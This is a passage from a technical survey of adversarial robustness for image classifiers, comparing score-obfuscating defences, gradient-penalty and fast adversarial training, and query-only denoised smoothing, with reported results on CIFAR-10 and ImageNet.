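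In a simplified version, the service divides the possible values of the margin, which is the correct logit minus the strongest wrong one, into intervals of width 4. It then reflects the true margin about the midpoint of its interval, so it returns 7 for a true margin of 5 and 6.9 for 5.1. An attacker trying to reduce the margin sees the returned margin fall when the true one rises, and so raises the true margin towards 8, the top of the interval. The predicted label never changes, because positive margins stay positive.

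Large steps expose the defence because they move the returned margin in the same direction as the true margin. For example, a change that reduces the true margin from 5 to 1 reduces the returned margin from 7 to 3. A defence that depends only on the margin can only change the gradient's length or reverse its direction, so an attacker who suspects a reversal can try stepping the opposite way. The Pendulum attack, from the paper on random logit scaling, does this when progress stalls.

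The version Javeri and colleagues tested follows a sine wave instead of straight lines because an earlier test found the linear version vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Against a vision transformer with this defence, an ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of ImageNet photographs, and the Pendulum version of the attack succeeded on 40.5%.

### How the Gradient Confusion Defense chooses its scores

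The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), proposed by Javeri and colleagues, tries to turn the gradient as well. Let $p$ be the network's probabilities, $\tilde p$ the ones it returns, and $\tilde g$ the gradient of the loss that the attacker calculates from $\tilde p$. For every query, the service looks for scores that solve

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ g\cdot\tilde g\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\tilde p-p\|_1\le\xi,$$

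where $\tilde p$ must be a valid set of probabilities with the same top label. The limit $\xi$ was 0.5 in the experiments. Scores can differ by at most 2 on this measure, when all the probability moves to other labels.

The service can't solve this directly, because $\tilde g$ depends on how the returned scores would change at neighbouring images, where it would have to solve the same problem again. GCD therefore assumes that the returned logits have the same input gradients as the real ones. Let $J$ be the matrix whose columns are the logits' input gradients, and $a$ the gradient of the true loss with respect to the logits. The method then takes four steps:

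1. Calculate $-J^\top J\,a$, the direction in logit space that opposes the true gradient most strongly.
2. Search numerically for scores whose own loss gradient in logit space points as far as possible in that direction, within the limit $\xi$. On ImageNet, change only the 20 labels with the most extreme values in step 1.
3. Rescale the scores so that they add up to 1.
4. If the top label has changed, adjust the two scores involved to restore it.

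Javeri and colleagues report about 15% more inference time. That is surprisingly little, since step 1 needs derivatives through the network, and backpropagation alone usually takes longer than an ordinary prediction. An operator should measure the added time on its own hardware.

The defence also distorts the scores that honest users receive. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the returned scores differed from the real ones by 0.58 on average and 1.25 at most. Both exceed the limit of 0.5, presumably because steps 3 and 4 come after the constrained search. A difference of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability moved between labels. The corresponding averages were 0.33 for random logit scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. Users who rely on the confidence, for example to decide when a person should check the result, would notice the difference.

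### Results at 1,000 queries

The table gives the attack success rates that Javeri and colleagues measured on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They used 1,000 images, with at most 1,000 queries per image and perturbation limits of 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$ and 1 in $\ell_2$. One of them also co-wrote the paper on random logit scaling.

| Defence | Lost accuracy (points) | Bandit, $\ell_2$ | Bandit, $\ell_\infty$ | SignHunter, $\ell_\infty$ | Square, $\ell_\infty$ |
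|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.7% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Input noise (RND) | 1.0 | 11.6% | 41.5% | 66.5% | 80.5% |
| Noise on the logits, $s=1$ | 0.6 | 12.5% | 47.7% | 38.8% | 64.1% |
| Random logit scaling | **0** | 4.2% | **25.1%** | 21.1% | 47.3% |
| AAA | 0.1 | 3.3% | 38.1% | 32.1% | 43.4% |
| GCD | **0** | **0.9%** | 28.1% | **14.5%** | **30.7%** |

Attacks succeeded least often against GCD in three of these four columns. Square Attack's remaining successes against GCD took only 11 queries on average, so many probably came from the striped starting pattern, before misleading scores could have much effect.

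The advantage did not carry over fully to ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, GCD reduced the bandit attack's success rate under the $\ell_\infty$ limit from 87.1% to 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for AAA, but AAA did best against Square Attack. On a vision transformer, AAA did better than GCD against both SignHunter (a success rate of 15.1%, compared with 21.4% for GCD) and Square Attack (26.7%, compared with 33.8%).

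The adaptive tests used Square Attack on the same vision transformer. One attacker averaged ten answers per query, and the other used the Pendulum method.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | **30.1%** |

Assuming the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, both adaptive attacks on GCD did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images. Averaging ten answers could not help, because GCD is deterministic and returns the same answer each time. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how GCD would withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try larger probes, or a loss other than the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is the loss GCD is designed to corrupt. It would also be useful to test GCD with a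 budget of 10,000 queries.

### Whether the theory supports the results

Javeri and colleagues offer a theorem about an attacker who uses estimated gradients. In a simplified model, the service answers each query honestly with probability $w$ and otherwise returns misleading scores. Averaged over $T$ steps, the gradients of slightly smoothed losses satisfy

$$w\,\|g\|_2^2+(1-w)\,g\cdot\tilde g\ \le\ \frac{B}{\sqrt T},$$

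where $B$ depends on the dimension and the steepness of the losses. A small $\|g\|_2$ means that the attacker has come close to an optimum. Dividing by $w$ gives an upper bound on $\|g\|_2^2$, and if $g\cdot\tilde g$ is negative, that bound grows without limit as $w$ approaches zero. The paper takes this as a reason to set $w=0$, as GCD does.

A looser upper bound doesn't prove slower convergence. Suppose one theorem guarantees that an attack succeeds within 1,000 steps on the undefended model, and another guarantees success within 10,000 steps on the defended model. The attack may still take 100 steps on both. To prove a slowdown, the theorem would have to show that no attack of this kind can finish sooner. At $w=0$ the bound on $\|g\|_2^2$ is infinite, so it doesn't limit $\|g\|_2^2$ at all.

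A simpler argument works when $g\cdot\tilde g$ is negative, because a small step along $\tilde g$ then lowers the true loss, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. But the average angles the paper measured between the two gradients were all below 90 degrees, so $g\cdot\tilde g$ was positive on average. The averages ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees for ten ImageNet photographs, with many around 50, and were about 25 to 28 degrees on CIFAR-10.

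GCD's approximation makes a reversal difficult. With two labels, changing the scores can change the gradient's length in logit space but not its direction. With more labels, it can also change the direction, but every component keeps its sign or becomes zero as long as the top two labels stay the same. A reversal is then possible only if the input gradients of different logits overlap enough.

When $\tilde g$ is as long as $g$ and the angle between them is 50 degrees, the theorem gives the attacker a guarantee. In this case $g\cdot\tilde g=0.64\,\|g\|_2^2$, so at $w=0$ the inequality gives $\|g\|_2^2\le1.56\,B/\sqrt T$ on average. The attacker can offset the factor of 1.56 by taking 2.4 times as many steps.

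A second theorem concerns random search. For small steps, the probability that the scores lead to a wrong decision is about the angle divided by 180 degrees, or 28% at 50 degrees. However, the mistakes fall mostly on changes that hardly affect the loss. For random Gaussian directions, the expected first-order progress is its normal value times the cosine of the angle, so at 50 degrees the search still makes 64% of its usual progress.

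Neither calculation explains why the bandit attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 0.9% on CIFAR-10, where the angle was smaller still. They also don't explain how AAA reduced the rate to 3.3% when its average angle settled at only 8 to 10 degrees. The defences must therefore also disturb the attack in some other way. Perhaps GCD's numerical search returns slightly different kinds of solution for neighbouring images, which would make the loss jump. The approximation that the real and returned logits have the same input gradients would not account for such jumps, because two functions can have similar values and very different slopes.

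An evaluator can test this by measuring finite differences through the complete defence, along the true gradient at several values of $h$. If the slope is erratic at small $h$ and roughly correct at large $h$, the defence is acting like noise, and larger probes should defeat much of it.

### Attacks that avoid the corrupted scores

None of these defences removes adversarial examples. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients on the original network and ignore the scores the service returns. Park and colleagues found that averaging a few samples per step overcame the noise, even when a white-box attack had to use the noisy outputs.

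A second way to get around these defences is to use adversarial examples made on another network, which requires no finite differences. Attacks that combine such a surrogate network with queries lose only part of their information to the defence. Against the input noise of Byun and colleagues, one such attack, Subspace Attack, still succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet photographs, while no other attack in their ImageNet tests exceeded 16.4% at the same noise level.

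GCD and random logit scaling keep the predicted label of every image, so a label-only attack runs exactly as it would without them. Such attacks can succeed with few queries, and RayS needed only 529 on average in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. AAA is almost as vulnerable to these attacks because it changes very few labels.

Random noise can protect against label-only attacks because it sometimes changes the label near a decision boundary, but these changes also reduce clean accuracy somewhat. If the operator adds noise to the scores and then restores the original label, clean accuracy recovers but the protection against label-only attacks is lost.

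### The case for raising the query cost

Defenders can accept all of this and still find the defences worthwhile. Aithal and Li assume that nothing can completely stop an attacker with unlimited resources, and focus on controlling the number of queries. Queries take time and may cost money, and a long series of nearly identical images can attract attention. Some services could also store past queries to detect such series.

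Input noise can substantially increase the number of queries an attack needs. Without a defence, HopSkipJump fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Byun and colleagues on 86.4% of images with 2,000 queries per image. With input noise, the best adaptive version of the attack reached only 46.6% with 200,000. At ten queries a second, 2,000 queries take about three minutes and 200,000 take about five and a half hours.

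Input noise also reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. In the same study, the adversarially trained ImageNet network had a clean accuracy of 57.9%, while input noise of 0.01 kept it at 75.5%. Combining the two defences lowered Subspace Attack's success rate to 42.4% of images, from 81.6% against adversarial training alone and 61.2% against noise alone.

How much a defence increases an attacker's effort depends on the easiest attack that still works. An operator whose model returns scores should therefore test label-only and surrogate-based attacks as well as score-based ones, and credit the defence only with the increase in the minimum effort across all three.

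## Training defences with estimated gradients

A defender can also train the network to remove adversarial examples instead of making them harder to find. With access to the network's weights, the defender can compute the input gradient exactly. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the image, so training can shrink the gradient there without removing adversarial examples farther away. A defender who can only query the model must use the same noisy estimates as an attacker, and needs one for every training image.

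### Penalising the gradient's length

Because the largest first-order rise in loss is proportional to the size of the gradient, one defence trains the network to have small input gradients:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|g\|^2\Big].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm is $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks.

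Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the $\ell_2$ version on small images of digits and letters. Networks trained with the penalty were generally more accurate than adversarially trained ones on FGSM examples made on other networks, when $\epsilon$ was larger than the 0.3 used in training. The penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to examples made on those same networks. Combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone on photographs of house numbers.

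Reducing the penalty requires knowing how each weight $\theta_k$ affects $g$. The derivative of $\tfrac12\|g\|_2^2$ with respect to $\theta_k$ is $g\cdot\partial g/\partial\theta_k$, which contains second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to an input value and once with respect to the weight. Double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991, calculates this in two passes. The first computes $g$, and the second differentiates through that calculation with respect to the weights. This takes a lot of computation for large networks.

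### One finite difference instead

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the second derivatives with a finite difference:

1. Compute $g$ by ordinary backpropagation and scale it to length 1. Call the result $n$ and treat it as a constant from here on.
2. Calculate the loss at $x$ and at $x+hn$, and use

$$\|g\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hn,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\right)^2$$

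as the penalty. Ordinary backpropagation then gives its derivatives with respect to the weights.

Treating $n$ as a constant introduces no first-order error. A weight change also turns $n$ slightly, but because $n$ has fixed length, its first-order change is perpendicular to $n$ and doesn't affect the slope $g\cdot n$.

The estimate has no sampling error, however large $d$ is, because backpropagation has already found the direction of $g$. If the trainer had to estimate that direction from 100 random probes on an ImageNet photograph, the slope along the estimated direction would be about 2.6% of $\|g\|_2$, and its square 0.07% of $\|g\|_2^2$. Slopes along random directions can still give the gradient's length, but not a good weight update, because they also change when $g$ changes direction but not length.

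Scaling $n$ to length 1 keeps the probe short. A step of $hg$ would be longest where the loss is steepest, and the curvature error could become large there. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Finlay and Oberman use the direction $\mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt d$, along which the slope is $\|g\|_1/\sqrt d$. The squared slope is $d$ times smaller than $\|g\|_1^2$, so $\lambda$ must be $d$ times larger to give the same penalty. On CIFAR-10 networks, the finite difference was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

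A short gradient does not guarantee robustness. If the loss is the score gap, which is negative for a correct prediction, Finlay and Oberman prove that no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the label as long as

$$-L(x)\ \ge\ \epsilon\,\|g\|+\omega(\epsilon),$$

where $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the largest error of the linear approximation within that distance. Defensive distillation can shrink the gradient without improving robustness, because the lead of the correct label shrinks as well.

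For a real network, $\omega(\epsilon)$ can only be estimated by sampling, so the condition is not a reliable certificate. For the CIFAR-10 network with the strongest $\ell_1$ penalty, the condition implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but attacks raised the error rate to 58.7%.

Finlay and Oberman argue that the finite difference also reduces $\omega$, because its error depends on curvature. However, they used $h=0.01$, while an attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. The penalty therefore measures how the loss changes over less than 1% of that distance.

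The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including PGD and the gradient-free Boundary Attack, and kept the best result for each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **95.6** | 29.2 | 1.1 | **2.1** |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
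| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 7 steps at 2/255 | 93.8 | **83.2** | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 7 steps at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | **54.0** | 12.1 |

At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the stronger penalty comes within two points of adversarial training and takes half the time. At 8/255, it is almost 13 points behind the network trained for that limit, but its clean accuracy is seven points higher.

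On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ penalty took 33.9 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20.3 hours without it. The penalty raised top-five accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 10% to 47%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4%. Finlay and Oberman could not run adversarial training for comparison, so their claim to match it is based on their CIFAR-10 results.

### Near-parity on ImageNet in 2024

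In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made that comparison with Swin-B, a vision transformer. They returned to double backpropagation and penalised $\|g\|_1$ instead of its square. Both robust models started from the same kind of pretrained network and trained for 100 passes over ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

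| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **84.19** | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.75** |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20 | **72.46** | **67.38** | **56.12** | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalised model reaches 92% of the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy with 63% of the computation and no adversarial examples in training.

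The researchers' checks provide evidence against gradient masking, a concern with any defence that shrinks gradients. They used AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Doubling the steps of the other attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained model were less effective than direct PGD. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation limit grew.

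The penalty controls the loss only at the original image, which probably explains why the gap between the models widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. The two models' gradients had the same average length on clean images, but the penalised model's gradient grew faster along the path of an attack.

The method also depends heavily on the network's activation function. A ResNet-50 with the usual ReLU units reached only 6.8% robust accuracy with the penalty, and its clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, a smooth alternative, the same training gave 30.0% robust accuracy and 60.3% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave about 32% robust accuracy with either activation function.

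A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. The input gradient depends on these slopes, but double backpropagation treats them as fixed, so the weight update does not account for units that switch on or off. A finite difference does reflect units that switch between $x$ and $x+hn$, so this experiment does not rule out Finlay and Oberman's method for ReLU networks.

The gradient's direction also affects robustness. In another experiment, the researchers did not constrain the gradient's length, but trained the network so that the gradients of likely labels' scores would match the edges in each image. This alone gave 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255.

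### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with one FGSM step takes four passes through the network per batch, compared with five for the gradient penalty and eight for PGD with three steps. However, it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero within a few epochs (passes over the training set) while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

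FGSM assumes that the gradient at $x$ describes the loss all the way to the perturbation limit. Suppose that after a fraction $t$ of the FGSM step, the loss has changed by

$$4t-5t^2 .$$

The slope at the original image is 4 per full step, so FGSM's linear approximation gives a rise of 4, but the loss rises by only 0.8 over the first 40% of the step and then falls to 1 below its starting value. FGSM training uses only the endpoint, where the network already does well, while PGD with shorter steps finds the peak. Training can therefore lower the loss at the endpoint either by flattening the loss around the image or by curving it so that the FGSM step overshoots the peak.

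Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observed the collapse when they trained a Swin transformer with FGSM. Up to epoch 43, the FGSM-trained model was only 0.8 points less robust to PGD than the gradient-penalty model. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.8% under 100-step PGD, while the gradient-penalty model did not collapse.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls training examples like the one above abnormal because the attack lowers their loss instead of raising it as intended. A few appear before the collapse, when the classifier is only slightly distorted. Penalising changes in these examples prevented the collapse with negligible overhead, which is better evidence that they help cause it than their early appearance alone.

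Two other accounts describe what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. The forgetting could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as a cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. FGSM could supply such a pattern because its perturbation depends on the correct label and can reveal it. In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez guarded against this leak by computing their training perturbations from the predicted label.

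### Keeping the one-step gradient representative

The simplest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point within the limit. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can prevent the collapse, according to *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training. However, the Swin transformer still collapsed with a random start. Other methods in *SORA*'s survey use stronger noise, adapt the step size during training, or start from perturbations saved earlier in training. A 2025 method sets each image's step size by comparing the starting noise with the gradient direction.

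Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, addresses the failed assumption directly. It adds the penalty

$$1-\cos\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a random perturbation within the limit. If the loss is linear, the two gradients agree and the penalty is zero. In the example above, the slope changes sign after 40% of the step, so beyond that point the cosine along this line is −1. Unlike a penalty on the gradient's length, alignment permits steep gradients as long as they keep their direction. But it needs second derivatives again, which uses up part of the time that FGSM saves.

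In 2023, Rocamora and colleagues avoided second derivatives by comparing the loss at three points: two random perturbations of the image and a third point on the line between them. If the loss is linear, its value at the third point is the weighted average of its values at the other two, and the penalty is the squared deviation from that average.

Random points are an imperfect test of the path an attack takes, because a uniformly random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 photograph typically moves the image only about a hundredth as far along the FGSM direction as FGSM does. A defender should therefore also measure the cosine between the gradients at the original image and at the FGSM example, count abnormal examples, and run PGD with at least ten steps on held-out images after every epoch. If PGD accuracy drops suddenly while FGSM accuracy rises, the defender should keep the last checkpoint before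 the drop.

### Smoothing a model that can only be queried

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have no access to its weights. It can still put its own processing in front of the model, and randomised smoothing gives such a system a guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the most common label has probability $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

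$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a certified radius of 0.64. In practice, the defender estimates both probabilities from a large sample and uses cautious bounds on them, so the certificate holds with high confidence.

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above $r$. The calculation doesn't use an attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it. A bad gradient during training therefore weakens the defence without making it look stronger than it is.

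An ordinary classifier copes badly with such heavy noise. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore puts a trained denoiser $D$ in front of the classifier $f$. For a noisy image $x+\xi$, its training loss is

$$\|D(x+\xi)-x\|_2^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(D(x+\xi)),\,f(x)\big).$$

The first term favours a denoised image that is close to the clean one. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, favours a denoised image that the classifier labels the same way as the clean one. Training on the second term requires the classifier's input gradient at the denoised image.

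Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, first estimated that gradient directly from scores. The defender treats the estimate $\hat g$ as a constant and backpropagates $\hat g\cdot D(x+\xi)$ through the denoiser, whose weights are known. On CIFAR-10, with 192 random directions, the estimate has a cosine of 0.24 with the true gradient and is about four times as long. The excess length doesn't affect PGD, but in ordinary training it carries through to the weight updates, where the noise can outweigh the exact gradient of the first term. Averaging over a batch of images helps, but the trained system's accuracy without an attack was still only 44.8%, compared with 71.8% when the gradient came from backpropagation instead.

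### Estimating in an autoencoder's smaller space

ZO-AE-DS inserts an autoencoder with a 192-number code between the denoiser and the classifier. The defender keeps the decoder fixed and treats it as part of the black box, so the gradient to estimate has 192 dimensions instead of 3,072. Probing each coordinate once takes 193 queries and leaves no sampling error. The defender then backpropagates the estimate through the encoder and the denoiser.

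The table gives certified accuracy in percent for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$. The cosines come from the formulas for random and coordinate-wise probing and apply to the space where each method estimates the gradient.

| Training | Cosine | $r=0$ | $r=0.25$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 192 random directions | 0.24 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| ZO-AE-DS, 20 random | 0.31 | 42.7 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
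| ZO-AE-DS, 192 random | 0.71 | 63.1 | 45.7 | 27.8 | 10.9 |
| ZO-AE-DS, 192 coordinates | 1.00 | 72.2 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| White-box denoised smoothing | 1 | 71.8 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 11.9 |
| White-box, with autoencoder | 1 | 76.0 | 59.1 | 38.5 | 18.2 |
| White-box, classifier trained on noise | 1 | **76.4** | **60.6** | **41.2** | **21.1** |

Among the query-based methods, certified accuracy rises with the cosine at every radius above zero. The defence certifies more images with 20 queries in the small space than with 192 in the full one.

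ZO-AE-DS beats white-box denoised smoothing, but the autoencoder also improves the white-box version, perhaps because it smooths the image further. A fair comparison gives both versions an autoencoder, and the one that estimates gradients then scores two to four points lower. The table lacks a useful baseline, a denoiser trained on only the first term of the loss, which would need no queries.

The number of queries limits where a defender can use the method. Training on 50,000 images for 600 epochs, with 193 queries per image in each epoch, takes almost six billion queries. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on their own hardware, where an epoch took 29 minutes instead of one minute. A remote service that answers 1,000 queries a second would need more than two months.

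### Preserving detail in larger images

AutoZOOM's decoder only produces a perturbation, which the attack adds to an intact image. In ZO-AE-DS, the classifier receives only the decoder's output, so it loses any detail that the compression removes. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compressed 150,528 values to 1,152. The autoencoder alone reduced white-box accuracy from 89.3% to 71.1% at radius zero, and estimating the gradient reduced accuracy further to 63.6%.

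*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) replaces the denoiser with a U-Net, whose skip connections carry fine detail past its compressed middle layers. The resulting method, ZO-RUDS, needs no autoencoder. With 192 random directions on CIFAR-10, it reached a certified accuracy of 77.9% at radius zero and 58.9% at 0.25. The U-Net doesn't make the gradient estimate more accurate, because the gradient still has 3,072 dimensions and the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is still 0.24. This noise still matters at larger radii. At 0.75, ZO-RUDS certified 21.9% of images, compared with 34.6% for the same system trained by backpropagation.

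A version with an autoencoder, ZO-AE-RUDS, certified 61.3% of images at radius 0.25. Most of this gain seems to come from a term in the training loss that matches the overall distribution of the classifier's features on clean and denoised images. With cross-entropy alone, the system certified 54.9% at that radius, the same as Zhang and colleagues had reported for ZO-AE-DS. More queries should not make the results worse, but at radius 0.75 ZO-AE-RUDS certified 30.2% of images with 100 queries per estimate and only 23.2% with 192.

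*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also dropped the autoencoder because it degrades the image the classifier receives. DeepZero is a general method for training networks from loss values alone. It shifts one weight at a time and measures the change in loss. To save queries, it probes only a changing subset of the weights at each step, and a pruning method sets in advance how many to probe in each layer. In a test with small networks on CIFAR-10, probing every weight once gave about the same accuracy as backpropagation, while probing the same number of random directions gave much lower accuracy.

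The table gives certified accuracy in percent on the ten-class ImageNet subset. Both query-based methods used 1,152 queries per gradient estimate.

| Training | $r=0$ | $r=0.25$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AE-DS | 63.6 | 52.8 | 43.1 | 32.7 |
| DeepZero | 86.0 | 76.6 | 61.8 | 43.1 |
| White-box, with autoencoder | 71.1 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 42.9 |
| White-box denoised smoothing | **89.3** | **81.7** | **68.9** | **49.8** |

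DeepZero comes within three to seven points of white-box denoised smoothing and beats even the white-box system that uses an autoencoder, so on these images compression reduced performance more than estimating the gradients did. Although the subset has only about 38,000 training images, one pass over them takes 44 million queries, at 1,152 per image. The certificates also cover much smaller changes than the usual $\ell_\infty$ tests. A change of 4/255 to every value has an $\ell_2$ length about eight times the largest radius in the table.
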